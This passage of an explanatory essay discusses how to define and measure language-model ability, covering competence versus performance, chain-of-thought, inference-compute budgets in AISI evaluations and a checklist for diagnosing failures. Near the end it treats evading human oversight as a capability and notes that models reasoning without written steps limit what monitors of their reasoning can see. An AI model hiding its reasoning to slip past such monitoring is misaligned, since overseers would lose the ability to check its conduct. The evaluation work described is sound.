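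Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, give this view its best philosophical support. They adapt the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence and performance. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, and performance as how well its behaviour meets that standard in a test. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite being competent because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf criticise researchers for applying the distinction to language models almost entirely in one direction, doubting that successes show competence but accepting failures as evidence that it is missing. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) now warns against mistaking good performance for competence and bad performance for a lack of it.

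Some researchers compare a model that must answer at once to a student who fails to solve a problem in her head but solves it with pen and paper. In their terms, both face a computational bottleneck, which can hide competence. They also describe a bottleneck that doesn't involve writing. Geiping and colleagues built a model that repeats an internal block of layers as many times as the tester chooses. It had to complete a sentence about putting glow sticks in jars, in which the speaker "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few repeats the model preferred "jars", and after more it preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks".

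Millière and Rathkopf conclude that the early mistake is not evidence of inability. That is right if the model gets enough repeats, but the mistake is still good evidence that it can't complete this sentence with only a few, which matters to anyone who pays for each repeat. "Ideal conditions" also need a limit. If they include changes to the weights, even GPT-2 Small counts as competent at nine-digit multiplication, so the definition is useful only if the weights stay fixed.

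The ban on written reasoning can be an obstacle to the task or part of the task, depending on what the test is meant to measure. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024), Hu and Frank illustrate the difference with an arithmetic test. Larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, while putting the same numbers into a story or a picture changes what they call task demands, which are difficulties unrelated to the skill being tested.

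They measured the effect of such demands on 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In one test puzzle, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The model either had to produce the price of the coat, $1.50, or only had to give that answer a higher probability than the tempting wrong answer, $3. In another test, it either had to say which of two sentences was more grammatical or only had to give the grammatical one a higher probability. The models generally did better on the less demanding versions. The gap between versions tended to be smaller for larger models, and this trend was statistically significant for all four skills tested except solving puzzles like the one about the coat.

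Hu and Frank left chain of thought for later work. In 2022, written reasoning raised the largest PaLM model's score on GSM8K by 39 points and didn't help the smallest at all. If a ban on reasoning acted like the task demands they studied, lifting it should have helped weak models most. The ban probably acts differently because the steps in a word problem are part of the problem. An awkward answer format hides a result that the model has already computed, whereas a ban on working can stop the model from computing it. Those who hold that models compute by writing are therefore right that the ban changes the process, but that doesn't make the resulting failure merely a performance error.

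Some failures do look like slips. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses whether it is fair to overlook people's performance errors but not a model's. In Apple's Tower of Hanoi test, a single illegal move made a 255-move solution count as a failure, but few teachers would conclude from one such move that a pupil hadn't understood the puzzle.

GPT-4o did worse on the artificial grammars when it reasoned in writing, which is a difficulty for the view that writing is *the* way a model computes. Millière and Rathkopf allow for a similar problem inside a network, where memorised answers can interfere with a general method the network has also learned. A false rule in the model's own text might interfere in much the same way.

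It is also hard to say where the model's own process ends. If its text counts, a calculator it calls might count too, and so might the program that split the Tower of Hanoi into a million requests and counted the votes. Harding and Sharadin suggest that once the software around a model chains its outputs in complex ways, we should treat the whole as a new model. The 20-disc solution would then belong to the whole voting system rather than to the small models inside it.

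### What counts as trying

A long tradition in philosophy analyses ability with a conditional: someone can do a thing if she would do it were she to try. Harding and Sharadin adapt this to machine learning. Their definition, slightly reworded, is that a model is able to do X if there is some set of background conditions in which the following holds reliably:

if aiming at X best explains the model's output, then the output succeeds at X.

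They call the first half "trying" for convenience, and don't mean that the model has a will. They suggest testing for it by checking that the output changes when the tester alters something that matters to the task, and stays the same when the change doesn't matter. A model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" should give another answer if 23 becomes 24, and the same answer if the question becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" If the prompt begins "Whatever I ask, output 57", the answer is still correct, but it isn't evidence that the model can add because it won't change when 23 becomes 24.

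Harding and Sharadin write that chain-of-thought prompting doesn't change whether a model tries a task, but makes it more likely to succeed when it does. On this account, then, reasoning isn't part of trying. Solved examples in the prompt are different, because they can show the model which task to try. Since success under one good set of conditions is enough to establish ability, the 91% shows that Opus 4.5 is able to solve most of the competition problems, and the 45% doesn't count against that.

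The distinction works well for multiplication. When some small models get a digit wrong, the digit they give is usually still odd or even as it should be, so they seem to be attempting the product and failing. It works less well for the car wash. Forced to answer at once, Qwen3-32B preferred to walk 10 metres whether the destination was a coffee shop or a car wash. Someone who wants to wash their car needs to bring it, so by the behavioural test the model wasn't trying to solve that person's problem, and it may have been answering a question about distance instead.

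When Jo gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 four general steps to follow, every correct reply described the task as getting the car to the car wash. Reasoning seems to have changed what the model was trying to do. So reasoning can be part of trying when the model still has to work out what the question is about, and it can be necessary for success when the model understands the task but needs intermediate results. The default reading covers both cases, which is one reason "it could do it all along" is more convincing for some tasks than for others.

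Harding and Sharadin's test protocol discards outputs that don't count as attempts. It would probably remove the replies in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that a nine-disc puzzle was too long and listed moves without working them out. A tester could abuse this rule by dismissing every failure as a failure to try. Harding and Sharadin guard against this by having testers set the criterion for an attempt in advance. They also warn that a claim of ability is weak if the model tried on only a narrow range of questions.

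The older conditional analysis has a well-known problem with people who can't try. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined having a pathological aversion to red sweets because they look like drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he can't choose to, so it seems wrong to say he is able to take one. Harding and Sharadin face the same problem with a model that training has made incapable of trying to produce hate speech. They propose amending the analysis to require that some route to success be practically available to the model, and they measure availability by the probability the model assigns to texts that carry out the action.

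PaLM 2 usually gave an immediate, wrong price for the 16 glasses, but the reply that reached the correct price of $64 began with one of its ten most likely first tokens. The model could therefore write out the solution, though it was unlikely to. It would not be fair to say that a model "could write the steps but doesn't" if it gave almost no probability to any useful working under any ordinary prompt.

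### Naming the conditions

A third view is that every claim about ability is incomplete without the conditions it applies to. "Llama can find the city where Russ's spouse was born" is neither definitely true nor definitely false on this view, because Llama 3 8B succeeded when the spouse's name was in the text and did no better than chance when it had to supply the name without writing it.

*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, builds the condition into its definition of capability:

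Cap(X; a) = P(X = 1 | do(A = a)).

Here X = 1 means that the model succeeds at the task, and A is the state of the task's prerequisites. The "do" means that the tester sets A rather than observing it. The tester can leave the prerequisites to the model, supply them correctly or supply them incorrectly. For the question about Russ, the prerequisite is the name Hay, so Llama's two results come from different conditions and don't conflict. Supplying the wrong name would show whether the model follows the text or relies on what it learned about Russ.

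The strongest objection to this view is that people ask what a model can do in order to predict how it will perform in untested situations. If every prompt defines its own ability, a test result predicts nothing beyond that prompt. Qwen3.5-397B got 0% of four-digit products right without examples and 91% with ten. The obvious explanation is a single skill that the format hid when there were no examples, rather than two separate abilities. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) takes a middle course by defining a capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of questions that share relevant conditions. Under this definition, the result on one odd prompt doesn't determine whether a model has an ability.

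No one can list every condition that affects a result, but several repeatedly changed it in these cases: the model and its version, how the tester obtained the answer, how many tokens came before it, the format and examples, and the number of attempts. A claim about what a model can do is specific enough to check if it states these conditions.

This third view fits the cases best. Opus 4.5 may be unable to solve a problem in a single pass but able to solve it in writing, and these claims don't conflict if we name the conditions. Which conditions matter still depends on whether the answer is for a customer, a regulator or someone who monitors the model's reasoning.

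### How evaluators set a budget for reasoning

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) handles the problem by testing the same models with different amounts of computation. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), its researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt at a task, ten to a thousand times the usual allowance. They also drew on earlier cybersecurity tests. The token allowance covers everything the model reads and writes, including its use of tools, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of reasoning.

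McFadyen and colleagues gave reasoning a separate limit of 16,000 tokens per model call because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, reportedly peaks there. The best limit could well be different for mathematics or programming, and even this generous test didn't vary it.

According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. Models solved about 8% of the short hacking tasks only when the budget reached 10 million tokens. No model with less than 30 million tokens completed a longer exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On a set of medical conversations, by contrast, scores stopped rising within the usual budget.

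AISI therefore treats capability as a curve of score against budget. If the score is still rising when the test ends, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do. The institute is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a larger budget still lets the model solve harder tasks. McFadyen and colleagues point out that a cap on turns, a time limit or poor handling of long contexts can also flatten the curve, so a flat curve is weaker evidence of a true limit than it looks.

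Some of the extra success comes from generous rules. In one version of the experiment, the models could submit up to 999 answers and learned after each one whether it was right. That is reasonable for hacking, where an attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked, but the results are less informative about questions whose answers the user doesn't know. McFadyen and colleagues also ran a version without this feedback. They recommend that evaluators report such choices along with the score and compare models at matched budgets.

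Regulators have begun to address the same point. Companies that sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most capable general-purpose models, commit to minimising "under-elicitation", the failure to bring out what a model can do. The code lists adapting test-time compute as one way to do this. Signatories' testing must at least match what relevant malicious users could get out of the model, and must match how the signatories expect people to use it, but the code doesn't set a number of tokens. Signatories also commit to providing enough compute for long and repeated runs. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests as an example of what developers report doing.

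A developer could hardly meet this standard by testing a model with thinking switched off and then giving it to customers with thinking switched on. But tests that allow more reasoning aren't always more revealing. The code also lists evading human oversight among the capabilities to consider. If that oversight consists of reading a model's reasoning, evaluators need to know what the model can do without writing any. They should use examples, filler and repeated questions to bring out as much of that ability as they can.

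### Checking a failure

Greenblatt's test of Opus 4.5 can show how to investigate a failure. When the model answered immediately, it missed about 497 of the 907 competition problems. The checks that take the least effort come first, because the later ones are pointless if the test is broken.

1. Read the raw replies and confirm that a correct answer would have passed. Ten solved examples and a reply that already began "Answer:" make formatting errors unlikely here. Greenblatt expects more than 2% of the recorded answers to be wrong or garbled, which could explain some failures but nowhere near 497.

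2. Run the test again. With 907 problems, luck would move the score by about three percentage points either way. For a single question, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives a useful rule: if a model fails all of K attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/K, with 95% confidence. For 128 attempts that is 2.3%. For the ten attempts in Opper's car wash test it is 30%, or 26% by exact calculation.

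3. Let the model reason, and raise the token limit until the score stops rising. With up to 12,000 tokens Opus 4.5 solved 90.6%, so it could solve at least 412 of the 497 problems it had missed. If it had kept failing, inability in the broad sense would be more plausible.

4. Find out whether the model was free to write when it failed. If it was, add a nudge that contains nothing about the problem and count how many replies include working. Opus 4.5 wasn't free to write, so a habit of answering too soon can't explain its score.

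5. Keep the ban on working and change everything else within reason. Stating each problem five times raised the score to 51.2%. The model could therefore solve some 50 more problems without written steps than the original test suggested.

6. Make the task longer without making it different in kind. The model's accuracy fell as the competition problems got harder, which fits a limit on silent reasoning. Harder problems differ in other ways too, so lists of shuffles or chains of facts would give a cleaner test.

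The remaining explanation for most of the failures is a narrow inability: this model couldn't solve those problems without written steps, given the room it had. A report of the result might read:

Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of 907 competition problems when it was given ten solved examples and could not write out its reasoning. Under the same conditions, it solved 51% when the prompt stated each problem five times. It solved 91% when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

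Someone choosing a model for ordinary use needs the 91%, while someone who relies on reading its reasoning should start from the 51%.
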